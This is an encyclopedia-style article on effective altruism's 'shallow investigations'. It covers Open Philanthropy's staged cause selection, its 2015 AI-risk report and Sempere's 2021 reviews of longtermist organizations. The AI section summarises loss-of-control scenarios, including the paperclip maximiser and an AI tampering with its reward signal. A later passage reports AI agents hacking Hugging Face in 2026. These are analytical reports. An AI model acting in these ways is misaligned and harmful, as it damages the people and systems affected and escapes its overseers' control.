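# Shallow investigations and shallow evaluations in effective altruism

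## What a shallow investigation is and how it fits into a staged search

Effective altruism is a social movement and a field of research whose members try to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then give or work accordingly. A donor open to any cause could choose among hundreds of problems, too many to study properly. People in the movement therefore often begin with a quick, rough assessment, which they call "shallow", to help them decide what deserves more study. Since 2013, the funder Open Philanthropy has called its first look at a possible area of giving a *shallow investigation*. In 2021, the researcher Nuño Sempere called a set of quick reviews of organizations *shallow evaluations*.

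### From charities to causes

The practice began at GiveWell, an evaluator that recommends charities to donors. GiveWell at first looked for individual charities that could use more money for activities with proven, measurable results. It then started GiveWell Labs to look for good giving opportunities outside those limits, in partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell Labs took the name Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

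GiveWell Labs first set out to compare projects but soon switched to comparing causes. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2013) defined a cause roughly as a set of problems or opportunities whose people and organizations tend to deal with one another, and which an evaluator needs overlapping knowledge to judge. He made the switch partly because single projects had proved hard to judge without studying the field around them. His staff already knew the work of the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, but to get even a basic sense of its situation they had to do a small survey of who else funded that kind of research. In unfamiliar fields, their opinions of a single project changed with each new fact. Karnofsky also came to think that a lack of ready projects was weak evidence against a cause, because good projects may appear only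 after a funder has committed to the field for several years.

Karnofsky acknowledged that a funder can also give well by backing interventions with strong formal evidence in any field, or by backing outstanding people. He thought that the first approach leads mostly to global health anyway, and that the second is hard to carry out systematically beyond one's own acquaintances. The focus on causes rested on a guess, stated in Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* in 2012, that most of the variation in how much good philanthropists do comes from their choice of cause.

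### Three criteria and a common scale

Open Philanthropy compares causes on three criteria. *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. *Neglectedness* is how little others already do about it. *Tractability* is how much progress additional money can produce. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, a later explainer with the same title as the 2012 post, illustrates neglectedness by comparing cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills about eight times as many people but attracts about a hundred times as much research funding, or about twelve times as much per death.

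Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to check from outside, but it can mislead. When GiveWell published an update on the project in September 2013, a reader, Uri Katz, objected that the money in a well-funded cause may be badly allocated, with the best organizations overlooked. Alexander Berger, who led the investigations, replied that an outsider can quickly find out how much others spend but not how well they spend it. He accepted that the project would probably miss some good opportunities in crowded causes.

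Tractability has proved even harder to judge. Coefficient Giving now gives it somewhat less weight than in its early years, and importance significantly more, because a cause that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. It cites the campaign to permit more housing in American cities, which it funded early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California. Tractability is therefore difficult to assess in a shallow investigation, since even specialists with years in a field struggle to foresee such changes.

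The criteria are a proxy for cost-effectiveness, which Open Philanthropy also tries to estimate directly where it can, mainly in global health and wellbeing. There it converts gains in health and income into a single unit, defined as the good done by giving one dollar to a person with an income of $50,000 a year. Averting the loss of one year of healthy life (a disability-adjusted life year, or DALY) counts as 100,000 units. A program that averts one DALY for every $50 spent therefore produces 100,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000 units per dollar, written as "2,000x".

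A different "x" is common in effective altruism, the *multiple of GiveWell*:

multiple = (good done per dollar in the cause) ÷ (good done per dollar at GiveWell's top charities)

At "10x", a million dollars spent on the cause would do as much good as ten million given to those charities. The charities' cost-effectiveness is also an estimate. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving has re-evaluated how cost-effective GiveWell's recommendations are at the margin, so multiples from different years may use different benchmarks.

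### How the term arose

In May 2013 Karnofsky planned for staff to explore many causes at the "shallow" level, for about 20 hours each, and a smaller number for about three months each. Contractors would do the longer studies where possible. Berger hoped to finish about one shallow report a month. He and his colleagues had by then looked at climate change, international migration, migration within poor countries, and the detection of near-Earth asteroids. Some of these had already taken more than 20 hours, because "shallow" described how much the staff hoped to learn, and the time needed depended on the subject. Karnofsky wrote that merely getting a feel for the literature on climate change "took a significant investment".

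That August, Karnofsky explained the method to Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead in a phone call, transcribed as *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013). He said that in a shallow investigation, a researcher talks to two or three people who know the field, writes up notes, reads whatever they send, and drafts a report. In a medium-depth investigation, the researcher asks about 30 people basically the same questions over several months. He added that the terms were points on a spectrum, not rigid categories.

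By September the project had published ten shallow investigations and one medium-depth investigation, on open science. Two more medium-depth investigations, on geoengineering and criminal justice reform, were nearly complete. The project's full-time staff had done all of them, because it had failed to find suitable consultants. GiveWell now announced a third level, "deep dives" that would probably involve grants. Causes could evidently skip the earlier stages if staff already knew about them from other work. One of the seven candidates for a deep dive was malaria control, which had never gone through a formal shallow or medium-depth investigation, but staff knew the subject from evaluating a charity that distributes bednets.

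Karnofsky's team did not always start with the most promising cause. It was still learning how to investigate, and it favored subjects for which it had a workable plan and the right people. When Peter Hurford asked in a comment on the September update why the control of AI was getting no attention, Karnofsky replied that the team would look into it fairly soon, and that the order depended partly on ease of learning. The team's shallow investigation of AI risk followed in 2015.

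### The stages, one by one

The search starts from a long internal list. Staff add causes that they meet in conversation, in reading, and in the work of other foundations, and then pick out those likely to do well on the three criteria. In the shallow investigation that follows, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection*, they speak with a few experts, read some background material, and try to answer three questions:

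- What is the problem or opportunity, and how much does it matter?
- What could a funder or anyone else do about it?
- Which other people and organizations already work on it?

The questions correspond closely to importance, tractability and neglectedness. They have hardly changed since 2013, but the time allowed for answering them grew between Karnofsky's early descriptions and Open Philanthropy's job advertisement *Lead Researcher* (2022).

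| Stage | In 2013 | In 2022 | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | About 20 hours; two or three experts and as many papers | About three weeks; 3–5 experts and a handful of key papers or reports | Whether to study the cause further |
| Medium-depth | Several months; about 30 people | Up to a few months; usually 10–20 experts, sometimes a commissioned re-analysis of key research | Whether to look for someone to run a program |
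| Deep investigation or hiring | Consultants and exploratory grants, at around $100,000 per project | Search for a program officer | Which grants to make |

Three weeks of one person's full-time work is about 120 hours, six times the original budget. Reports from 2013 and 2022 are therefore based on different amounts of evidence, even though both are called shallow.

According to Karnofsky, a shallow investigation yields the conventional wisdom of a field's experts. In the *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, he compared the researcher's starting point to the knowledge of someone who has read a magazine article on the subject. Afterwards, the researcher has a more realistic picture of what people in the field do, what they argue about, and where a new funder might fit. That is enough to decide whether to drop a cause or keep considering it. Karnofsky warned that gaining high confidence or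 a strong sense of the specific giving opportunities would take much more time. With only two or three informants, the researcher also risks having called the wrong people.

A medium-depth investigation reduces that danger. Researchers hold many more conversations, review the academic literature at length, and sometimes recommend small "learning grants" to find out what there is to fund. Coefficient Giving describes the main output as a tentative conclusion about whether the cause is likely to offer enough grants above the funder's cost-effectiveness threshold, which staff call the "bar", to justify searching for a program officer. If the conclusion is favorable, the funder still has to decide which organizations to fund.

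Finding those organizations is left to the last stage, where making grants can itself be a way to do research. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, proposed lightly vetted grants to small organizations and academics, along with paid trials for possible program officers, mainly to learn from the results. Fifty such projects at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, a fraction of a percent of what Good Ventures expected to give over its lifetime, whereas staff time was scarce. He expected to learn little from many of the projects and reserved the right to stop following them up.

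After choosing a cause, Open Philanthropy hires a specialist, makes grants over several years, and reviews the area periodically. It will hold off on entering some areas if it cannot find the right person to lead them, so an important cause can pass every research test and still receive no program.

### Two reports from 2022 and a contest

Most published shallow investigations date from 2013 to 2016. GiveWell lists more than two dozen early ones, on subjects from software patents to large volcanic eruptions. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy published two new ones, both by its research fellow Lauren Gilbert. *New Shallow Investigations* (You 2022) introduced them as quick write-ups mainly for internal readers, and noted that the default after a shallow investigation is to go no further.

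Gilbert's report on telecommunications in low- and middle-income countries found randomized trials and quasi-experimental studies in which gaining internet access raised incomes substantially. She estimated that 3 to 9 percent of the world's population had no cellular service, and that about 40 percent either could not get mobile internet or did not use it, chiefly because of cost. Private companies did most of the spending, and they focused less on poor and rural customers than a philanthropist might. A funder could subsidize towers and internet cables, or lobby for lower tariffs on electronics, and a rough calculation suggested that the subsidies might be cost-effective. Her colleagues found the reported income effects surprisingly large and kept investigating them. The report only needed to establish that the topic merited a second look, and a large effect in a handful of studies was a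 good reason for one.

Her other subject was civil conflict. She estimated that civil wars cause about half as many DALYs as malaria and neglected tropical diseases combined, and also hold back growth in very poor countries. That made the problem very important and arguably neglected. The case for tractability was weaker, though there was some evidence that United Nations peacekeeping works, and donors could lobby for more of it. Mediation and cognitive behavioral therapy had suggestive results, and donors could pay for more research on them.

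In 2022, Open Philanthropy ran the Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest that invited the public to propose causes and answer research questions. Its *Guidance* recommended Gilbert's civil conflict report as an example of an excellent entry because it was open about its reasoning, attentive to uncertainty, and quantitative on all three criteria. Open Philanthropy asked entrants to write as if for its chief executive, avoid salesmanship, say where their evidence was weakest, and close with a list of open questions. It also told them not to contact anyone in the field, since desk research would suffice. An entry could therefore follow the form of a shallow investigation without the expert conversations that Karnofsky's version had mainly relied on.

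### The process in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's current description of its process keeps the same order. A researcher begins with interviews and background reading on the three questions, then moves to a medium-depth investigation, which now also includes outlining a possible strategy. If the cause meets the threshold, the organization launches a fund, which other donors can join, and hires someone to lead it. It says it has investigated hundreds of potential causes since 2012. It publishes less raw material than it did in 2014, when it released notes from nearly every conversation with an expert. Coefficient Giving wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that this practice "didn't scale well".

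Two recent reports show how broad the label has become. One, Coefficient Giving's *Hepatitis Delta* (late 2025), examined a liver infection that affects only people who also have hepatitis B. The researcher estimated the returns on four possible projects at 301x, 789x, 1,773x and 1,833x, against a threshold of roughly 2,000x, and advised against further work. The best option fell short by about 8 percent, but the report's estimates of the disease's burden ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 million DALYs a year, depending on the method. Estimates this uncertain cannot establish that the best project is below the threshold, but they do give a busy team a reason to look elsewhere first. The researcher noted that other funders could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

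Coefficient Giving's *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) is also a shallow investigation, yet it surveys about 50 possible interventions and reworks the published estimates of the burden. Its author starts from two figures. Some 14 million DALYs a year are *attributable* to resistance, meaning that they would disappear if every infection responded to drugs. Some 66 million are *associated* with it, meaning that they would disappear if the infections never occurred. Preventing infections does more good than the first figure captures, and no realistic program achieves the second, so the author takes a point between them:

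relevant burden = 14 + 0.30 × (66 − 14) ≈ 30 million DALYs

The 0.30 figure is a rough estimate, and each increase of 0.1 would add about 5 million DALYs. The author judged the cause promising, especially preventing infections and widening access to effective antibiotics, and set aside environmental containment, animal agriculture and efforts to reduce unnecessary prescribing.

Some exploration is less formal than these reports. Mousa (2026), in *Day in the Life*, describes making "incubation" grants in subjects outside the existing programs, based on calls with applicants and experts and a rough calculation of cost-effectiveness. She sometimes asks an expert for the best possible case against a project. Software has begun to speed up these calculations. A colleague built a tool that uses AI to draft them from a description of a grant, though Webster (2026), in *How We Use AI to Speed Up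 Our Work*, cautions that a human investigator still has to review the drafts.

All of this belongs to global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy also had a cause prioritization team for global catastrophic risks, the division that covers AI and pandemics, but wound it down in 2025. The team's last leader explained in a forum reply that the specialists already running those programs had wide remits, better networks and more expertise than the team's generalists. In global health, by contrast, a separate team could usefully study new literatures and build quantitative models.

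## A worked case: the 2015 shallow investigation of AI risk

On December 5, 2013, Peter Hurford brought up the problem of controlling AI in a comment on GiveWell's update. He knew that Karnofsky did not feel confident in donating to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. But he thought the problem deserved a closer look even if no outstanding organization was working on it. The next day, Karnofsky promised that it would get one.

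The staff already knew the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI, but they wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with those arguments. Between February and April 2014 they spoke with the computer science professors Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. They later paused the work because the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run group in Boston, was planning a conference on the subject for January 2015. Open Philanthropy published the shallow investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in August 2015, twenty months after Hurford's question.

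### How the report answers the standard questions

On importance, the staff described two main dangers. The first was losing control of a very capable system, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had analyzed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In one of Bostrom's deliberately simplified examples, a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. The AI pursues exactly the goal its makers gave it, but the goal was a bad one. The staff thought this scenario unlikely but the general kind of failure plausible, partly because of how human intelligence evolved. Our ancestors' intelligence grew over a fairly short time, perhaps by a small amount on some absolute scale, yet humans went from having limited influence to having a massive impact on the planet, so machines only somewhat more intelligent than people might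 also have very large effects.

The second danger was misuse. Governments could use machine learning to sift surveillance data, or eventually to automate military strategy. A country that expected a rival to do so might become less sure of its nuclear deterrent. The staff thought such risks could be as important as loss of control, although the organizations most active in the field had studied them much less.

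They also gave reasons for doubt. Narrow systems, such as one that only reads papers and proposes experiments, might change the world before any general AI exists. An AI might tamper with its own reward signal and do nothing worse. Progress from below human level to above it might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from matching the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. The staff concluded that a plausible risk with extremely large stakes was worth preparing for. This is an argument from expected value, but they estimated neither the probability of catastrophe nor the good done per dollar.

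The staff wrote that a funder could support technical research, work on law, economics and policy, and training for students. The technical ideas included building AI systems that learn human values instead of relying on hand-written goals, recognize when their predictions may be badly wrong, and stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Legal and policy researchers could study liability for autonomous systems or a ban on some autonomous weapons. The staff thought it was too early to campaign for regulation. They had little evidence that any of this would reduce the risk, but they and their two main advisers found it "intuitively plausible" that success on some of the research would help.

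The firmest findings were about who else was working on the problem. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about $1 million in 2013, and MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014. Three other organizations were too new to have figures. Elon Musk had just given FLI $10 million for research grants, more than four times those two amounts combined. FLI then received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million, so researchers were willing to enter the field if someone paid them.

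### The sources and their limits

Experts had hardly any conventional wisdom on AI risk for a shallow investigation to collect. Mainstream computer scientists had discussed the subject little before FLI's conference, and the staff found most of what those scientists had said unconvincing. The staff therefore had to judge the arguments themselves, which is harder than summarizing a few interviews.

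They drew on Bostrom's book, an online discussion among its critics, a survey of AI researchers, the three interviews and the conference. They had also been talking with MIRI and its donor Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, since 2011. Two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, supplied much of the rest. Steinhardt was then a doctoral student at Stanford, and Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a researcher at Baidu.

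Open Philanthropy acknowledged that readers could not check several of these claims. Its staff called the comparison with human evolution an impression and said they had not documented its factual claims. They also believed there was no clear way to build an advanced agent without such dangers, but wrote that their reasons "cannot be easily summarized". They had not vetted the survey's forecasts and thought doing so would be hard. Their passage on misuse relied largely on conversations with Amodei, who also reviewed and approved parts of it. His approval made it more likely that they had reported his opinion correctly, but it was not an independent check on that opinion.

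The advisers were also personally close to the people they advised. In *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described Amodei, Steinhardt and a third researcher, Chris Olah, as close friends, and acknowledged that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample. GiveWell staff disclosed in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that MIRI's former director now worked for GiveWell and that his successor shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.

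The staff did look for opponents. They approached senior computer scientists and read the critics of *Superintelligence*, many of whom, they thought, had mistakenly argued against conscious machines with hostile feelings. The staff's treatment of an open letter that followed the conference is less persuasive. Prominent researchers had signed it in support of work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The staff saw a reason for concern whether or not the signatories were worried about losing control of AI, because they took a lack of worry as a sign that experts were not examining the question carefully. The letter therefore could not do much to test the case.

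### A decision made before publication

By August 2015, Open Philanthropy had already made the decision that a shallow investigation is meant to inform. In March it had called AI risk "highly important and worthy of investment", citing the conference, the open letter and Musk's gift. It ranked the cause below biosecurity, its first priority, and was still unsure whether Musk's gift had left enough for another donor to do. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. In late June its representatives attended the meeting where a panel chose the winning proposals, and settled on a grant of $1,186,000. The account of that grant also came out in August.

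However, the research and the write-up did not happen at the same time. Open Philanthropy said in March that it had completed many investigations without writing them up, and its work on AI had begun well before the conference, so some of the evidence in the report must have informed the decision. Readers cannot tell which evidence the staff already had in March, so the report is better read as an explanation of the choice than as a record of how they made it.

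The staff also spent far more than the 20 hours planned in 2013. They had been discussing AI informally for four years and had sent people to a conference. The investigation was still shallow in the degree of confidence it reached, and the staff ended with a list of unanswered questions, including how soon advanced AI might arrive, which technical research mattered most and who should do it, and whether misuse or loss of control was the larger risk.

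### Grants, then interviews

The FLI grant settled some of the doubt about crowding. Musk's gift covered $6 million of awards, and after reading the first round of applications the staff concluded that good proposals would go unfunded, although they found fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate had implied. Musk had also required FLI to spend the money evenly over three years, which made it almost impossible to use the full budget if any winning project ran for less time than that. Open Philanthropy's money helped with both problems. GiveWell reported that the competition funded 37 projects, on subjects from learning human preferences to keeping weapons under human control. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and the staff thought this might partly explain why the winners included relatively little on deep learning, which has since become the basis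 of the most capable AI systems.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, staff put significant time into this grant and then came to think the cause could suit a full-time hire. They began a trial with Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition. By September 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015) listed AI among the top priorities. The grant seems to have done more than the report to raise the cause's standing.

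The larger commitment came in 2016, when Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post that shares the report's main title, that his team would commit more to AI than to any other cause that year, mainly in senior staff time. He had long considered the cause important and neglected but doubted its tractability. He changed his mind partly because of more conversations about technical problems that researchers could already work on, and partly because he now forecast at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. To have a higher expected value than work that is certain to matter, work with a 10 percent chance of mattering needs stakes more than ten times as large. Karnofsky judged that the stakes in AI were that much larger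 than those of the causes in American policy that his team had studied.

The team did not interview researchers on the scale of a medium-depth investigation until this point. It requested 35 conversations, deliberately including likely critics, and got 25. Karnofsky reported fewer strong skeptics than he had expected, and the team came away slightly more confident. But a few prominent researchers whom he suspected of being highly skeptical had declined to talk, and most of those the team interviewed had not thought much about the risks. He still worried that his advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber". The interviews could only partly relieve that worry, because they were confidential and took place after the team had chosen its priority.

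Funding grew slowly at first. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the total by October 2016 at about $7.5 million, including $5.5 million for a new center at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell, one of the three professors interviewed in 2014. The 2015 report had also raised the question of whether fellowships might help the field grow. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a side project by students connected with Stanford. The project started with a cohort of five fellows and became MATS, a training program that now takes cohorts of around 100. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) cites the program's own figure that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

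Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 300 times the FLI grant. Its annual AI giving is now comparable to its support for GiveWell's recommendations, which Reid (2026) put at $1 billion for 2026 in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

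### The forecast after eleven years

In 2015 the staff guessed that the largest risks were "probably still at least" a couple of decades away, which would mean 2035 or later. That now looks too late. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that many experts think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it has a team planning for that case. AI systems already do large amounts of software engineering. The 2015 report named cyberattacks as a possible future danger, and in July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked the developer platform Hugging Face over several days.

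The mistake did little harm to the argument, because the staff had counted a long wait as a reason against acting. If the danger was decades off, early efforts might be wasted because other people could do the important work later, when they understood the problem better. An earlier arrival weakens that objection. The staff had also cited the survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person within ten years. They could not vet that figure, but they took it as a reason to start early, since a research field needs years to mature.

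Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In his 2025 letter he wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets had "aged really well". That is hard to dispute as a judgment of AI's importance. A funder that insisted on randomized trials, expert agreement or a calculated return would have passed over AI in 2015, but the loose standard of a shallow investigation let the staff keep considering a speculative cause.

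It is harder to say how much the method contributed. The funder's staff had known the cause's advocates for years and might well have chosen it without a formal first stage. AI would also have become powerful whatever Open Philanthropy did, so the subject's growing importance is not evidence that the funder's grants have made AI safer. People also remember the AI case because it turned out to matter. Measuring how often shallow investigations pick the right causes would require a record of many such choices, including the causes the funder turned down.

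## Sempere's 2021 shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations

Choosing which organizations to fund is particularly hard under *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because nobody can observe the results that matter most. An evaluator can count the bednets a malaria charity hands out, but has nothing similar to count at an institute that hopes to prevent human extinction. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere (2021) tried to find out whether numerical estimates could still help. He worked with Ozzie Gooen at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small research group.

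Sempere at first hoped to produce estimates like GiveWell's, though far less certain. Even very uncertain estimates can guide a choice. In his example, organization A produces between 1 and 1,000,000 units of value from a given amount of resources, and organization B produces between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap, but a donor should still prefer A. If the ranges are 90 percent intervals, and the estimates are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1,000 for A and about 3 for B, and A has about an 85 percent chance of being better.

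### The format

Sempere reviewed nine organizations in the main text and, in an appendix, three he felt less sure about. He left out groups that mainly fund or support others. He also left out most AI safety organizations, because a forum writer known as Larks already compared them every year. He skipped the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting methods, because he lacked time and because its path to impact was "too solid". He thought most of the other organizations had an "impenetrable fog" in theirs. His sample therefore leaned towards the hard cases, so his difficulties do not show that every longtermist organization is hard to measure.

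Each review begins with a statement of confidence, such as "Brief and cursory". It then lists the questions an evaluator would have to answer to reach a numerical estimate, followed by tentative answers and sources. For ALLFED, which works on feeding people after disasters, Sempere asked how likely it is that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, and how strong the group's papers are on a scale from 1 to 5. For several organizations, he added numerical forecasts made on the prediction site Foretold.

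| Organization | What Sempere mainly relied on | Tentative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ALLFED (food after catastrophes) | Its own cost-effectiveness model, with his inputs | Solid case for the work, doubts about execution |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations (UK) | Its report on its own impact | Very cheap and promising |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | A skim of its researchers' past work | Too little work that he valued |
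| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, a US think tank) | Testimony to Congress, publications, Open Philanthropy's grants | Valuable, effect on policy unclear |
| Future of Life Institute | Past projects, remarks by colleagues | Uncertain |
| LessWrong (online forum) | Votes and new active users | Efficient source of research |
| Rethink Priorities (research group) | Its earlier work on invertebrates | Longtermist team too small to judge |
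| Simon Institute (policy group) | General reasoning about new organizations | Worth funding for two years |
| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | Its own annual review | Useful career changes, value of expansion uncertain |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (appendix) | Its research plans and others' reactions | Unenthusiastic about the plans, unsure overall |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, appendix) | Reputation | Favorable |
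| Global Priorities Institute (appendix) | Its annual report | Uncertain path to impact |

Sempere wondered whether he should have applied one set of criteria to all twelve organizations. Michael Aird, who worked for two of them, replied that different questions made sense because the organizations had different plans and could fail in different ways. But different questions also make the answers harder to compare.

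### Food after a catastrophe

ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies foods that people could produce for several years if a nuclear war blocked sunlight. It had estimated its own value in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Its model gave a 95 percent chance that an extra dollar for such foods would do more good than an extra dollar for reducing AI risk. For the hundred-millionth dollar, the chance was 60 percent. With his own inputs, Sempere got about 50 percent for the extra dollar and 15 percent for the hundred-millionth. He still agreed with the first estimate but thought the second was probably too low.

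David Denkenberger, who leads ALLFED, explained the core of the calculation in a comment. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within 30 years, that a war would destroy 10 percent of humanity's long-term potential, and that planning and research would prevent half of that loss:

gain = 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.005

That is half a percentage point of humanity's long-term potential. Sempere had misread the last factor as a share of the value of the entire future, which made ALLFED's range of 3–50 percent look absurd to him. After the correction, he raised his own range from 0–5 percent to 0–15 percent. He updated his spreadsheet but not the post, so the 50 percent in the post comes from the mistaken version.

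ALLFED and Sempere disagreed more about the cost of preparation than about the share of damage it would prevent. ALLFED assumed a cost of $30 million to $200 million, and Sempere assumed $50 million to $50 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about $77 million and $1.6 billion, so Sempere's is roughly 20 times as high. Their estimates of the share of damage prevented differed by a factor of about 3.5 at the midpoints. Sempere expected large cost overruns and cited the Manhattan Project and the F-35 fighter in his notes.

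However, Sempere's budget was for a different plan, with factories already running and supply chains already in place. Denkenberger replied that ALLFED's budget covered only preparation, since countries could convert existing paper factories to make food after a disaster. Sempere then guessed that ALLFED's plan would prevent 2 to 10 times less damage than his own. Since it also cost 20 times less, it would do 2 to 10 times as much good per dollar, which should have moved him noticeably towards ALLFED. He reported only that the correction about the shared damage figure had changed his estimates "slightly".

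Sempere still thought ALLFED was too confident. He argued that someone given $100 million in 1980 to prepare for an unspecified pandemic or financial crisis could hardly have reduced the harm from COVID-19 or the 2008 crash by more than 10 percent. Denkenberger answered that others had already spent billions on pandemic preparedness, whereas ALLFED could find no preparations for feeding populations through a catastrophe lasting several years. The first money spent on a problem usually achieves the most, which is a good reason to expect high returns. But it does not show that governments would remember and use the plans decades later, which was Sempere's main worry.

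Sempere concluded from the fall from 95 to 50 percent that ALLFED's figure looked badly calibrated. He also concluded that the case for its work was fairly robust, because even with a skeptic's inputs, money for ALLFED had an even chance of doing more good than money for AI safety. The second conclusion is reasonable, but the probability doesn't measure how much more or less good the money would do. If money for ALLFED is equally likely to do slightly less good than money for AI safety or a hundred times more, it does much more good on average.

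The weakest part of the review concerned ALLFED's competence. Sempere reported that some colleagues had a poor impression of its work, without giving their reasons, and suggested that independent experts examine it. He also wrote that ALLFED had not answered his questions about its staff and budget. Denkenberger could not find any such questions, and Sempere admitted that he had probably confused allfed.org with the group's real address, allfed.info.

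### The value of a vote

LessWrong is an online forum where people discuss rationality and AI, and where AI safety researchers publish some of their work. To estimate how much research it produces, Sempere assumed that 100 votes on posts represent about two weeks of a researcher's work. Users cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020:

40,000 ÷ 100 × 2 = 800 researcher-weeks

Sempere counted four weeks to a month, which gives 200 months, or about 17 years. Counting 52 weeks to a year gives 15.4 years. LessWrong had about six full-time staff, so either figure supports his conclusion that the site yields substantially more than one year of research per year of staff time.

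The conclusion depends almost entirely on how much work a vote is assumed to represent, and Sempere gave no evidence for that assumption. At 52 weeks to a year, LessWrong's advantage disappears if 100 votes represent less than about four working days. Votes also measure attention, so if twice as many people read and vote on the same posts, the estimate doubles even though nobody has done more research.

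Sempere also questioned whether writers would have published the same work elsewhere. If about 60 percent of it would have appeared anyway, the forum again adds no more than its staff could have produced as researchers. He noted that employees of MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit, wrote about a quarter of the most highly upvoted posts, which MIRI could presumably have published itself. But Steven Byrnes commented that he would not have entered AI safety without LessWrong. When he began posting in 2019, he had a full-time job, young children and no obviously relevant credentials, and by 2021 he was working on AI safety full-time. Vote counts don't measure the value of such a career change. Sempere described his graphs as a check on his intuitions, and they are too weak to support more than that.

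### Where the method fell short

Sempere did not rank the organizations. That would have required settling the remaining questions about each one and expressing all their effects in a common unit. Without such a unit, a donor cannot compare 17 researcher-years at LessWrong with an even chance that ALLFED is more cost-effective than AI safety work. Sempere considered counting research projects adjusted for quality, but a good project in one field may matter far more than an equally good one in another. He also considered the "microtopia", one millionth of the value of an ideal long-term future, which covers every field but which nobody knows how to measure. His third suggestion was to compare each organization with the least valuable longtermist grant that Open Philanthropy still makes.

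Longtermist organizations are hard to evaluate partly because, as Sempere observed, longtermists hope to do more good by working where impact is harder to measure. An evaluator who rewards measurable results may therefore steer money away from the work longtermists consider most valuable. 80,000 Hours, for example, mainly tracked how many people changed careers because of its advice, but it believed these changes accounted for only a minority of its value. Sempere had found from experience that measuring one part of an organization's impact and extrapolating to the whole leads to large errors.

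Sempere often deferred to others' judgment when he could not measure an organization's impact. He wrote that his review of FHI, a large institute at Oxford, "arguably shouldn't exist". FHI had several teams with different aims and no regular annual review, so he relied on its status, which he called a lagging indicator of quality. He read CSET's testimony to Congress and found it thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had changed any policy. He was reassured that Open Philanthropy had given CSET $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy may well have known more than he did, but an evaluation that relies on its judgment does not give readers an independent check on that judgment.

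For CSER, Sempere skimmed the past work of its 23 researchers and classed about five as aligned with his priorities, about four as uncertain, and about 14 as unaligned or unproductive. People who commented on a draft called this "almost unfairly subjective", and he published their objection. He later said that perhaps he should have averaged his opinion with that of CSER's leaders, who knew more and presumably thought their work valuable. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, pointed out that the same applied to every organization on the list. Sempere replied that the issue had stood out with CSER because his verdict was so negative.

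Sempere did not record the hours he spent on each organization. He thought the whole project had taken between two weeks and a month, working less than full-time. That means an average of less than about 13 hours per organization, which is below Karnofsky's original 20 hours for a shallow investigation.

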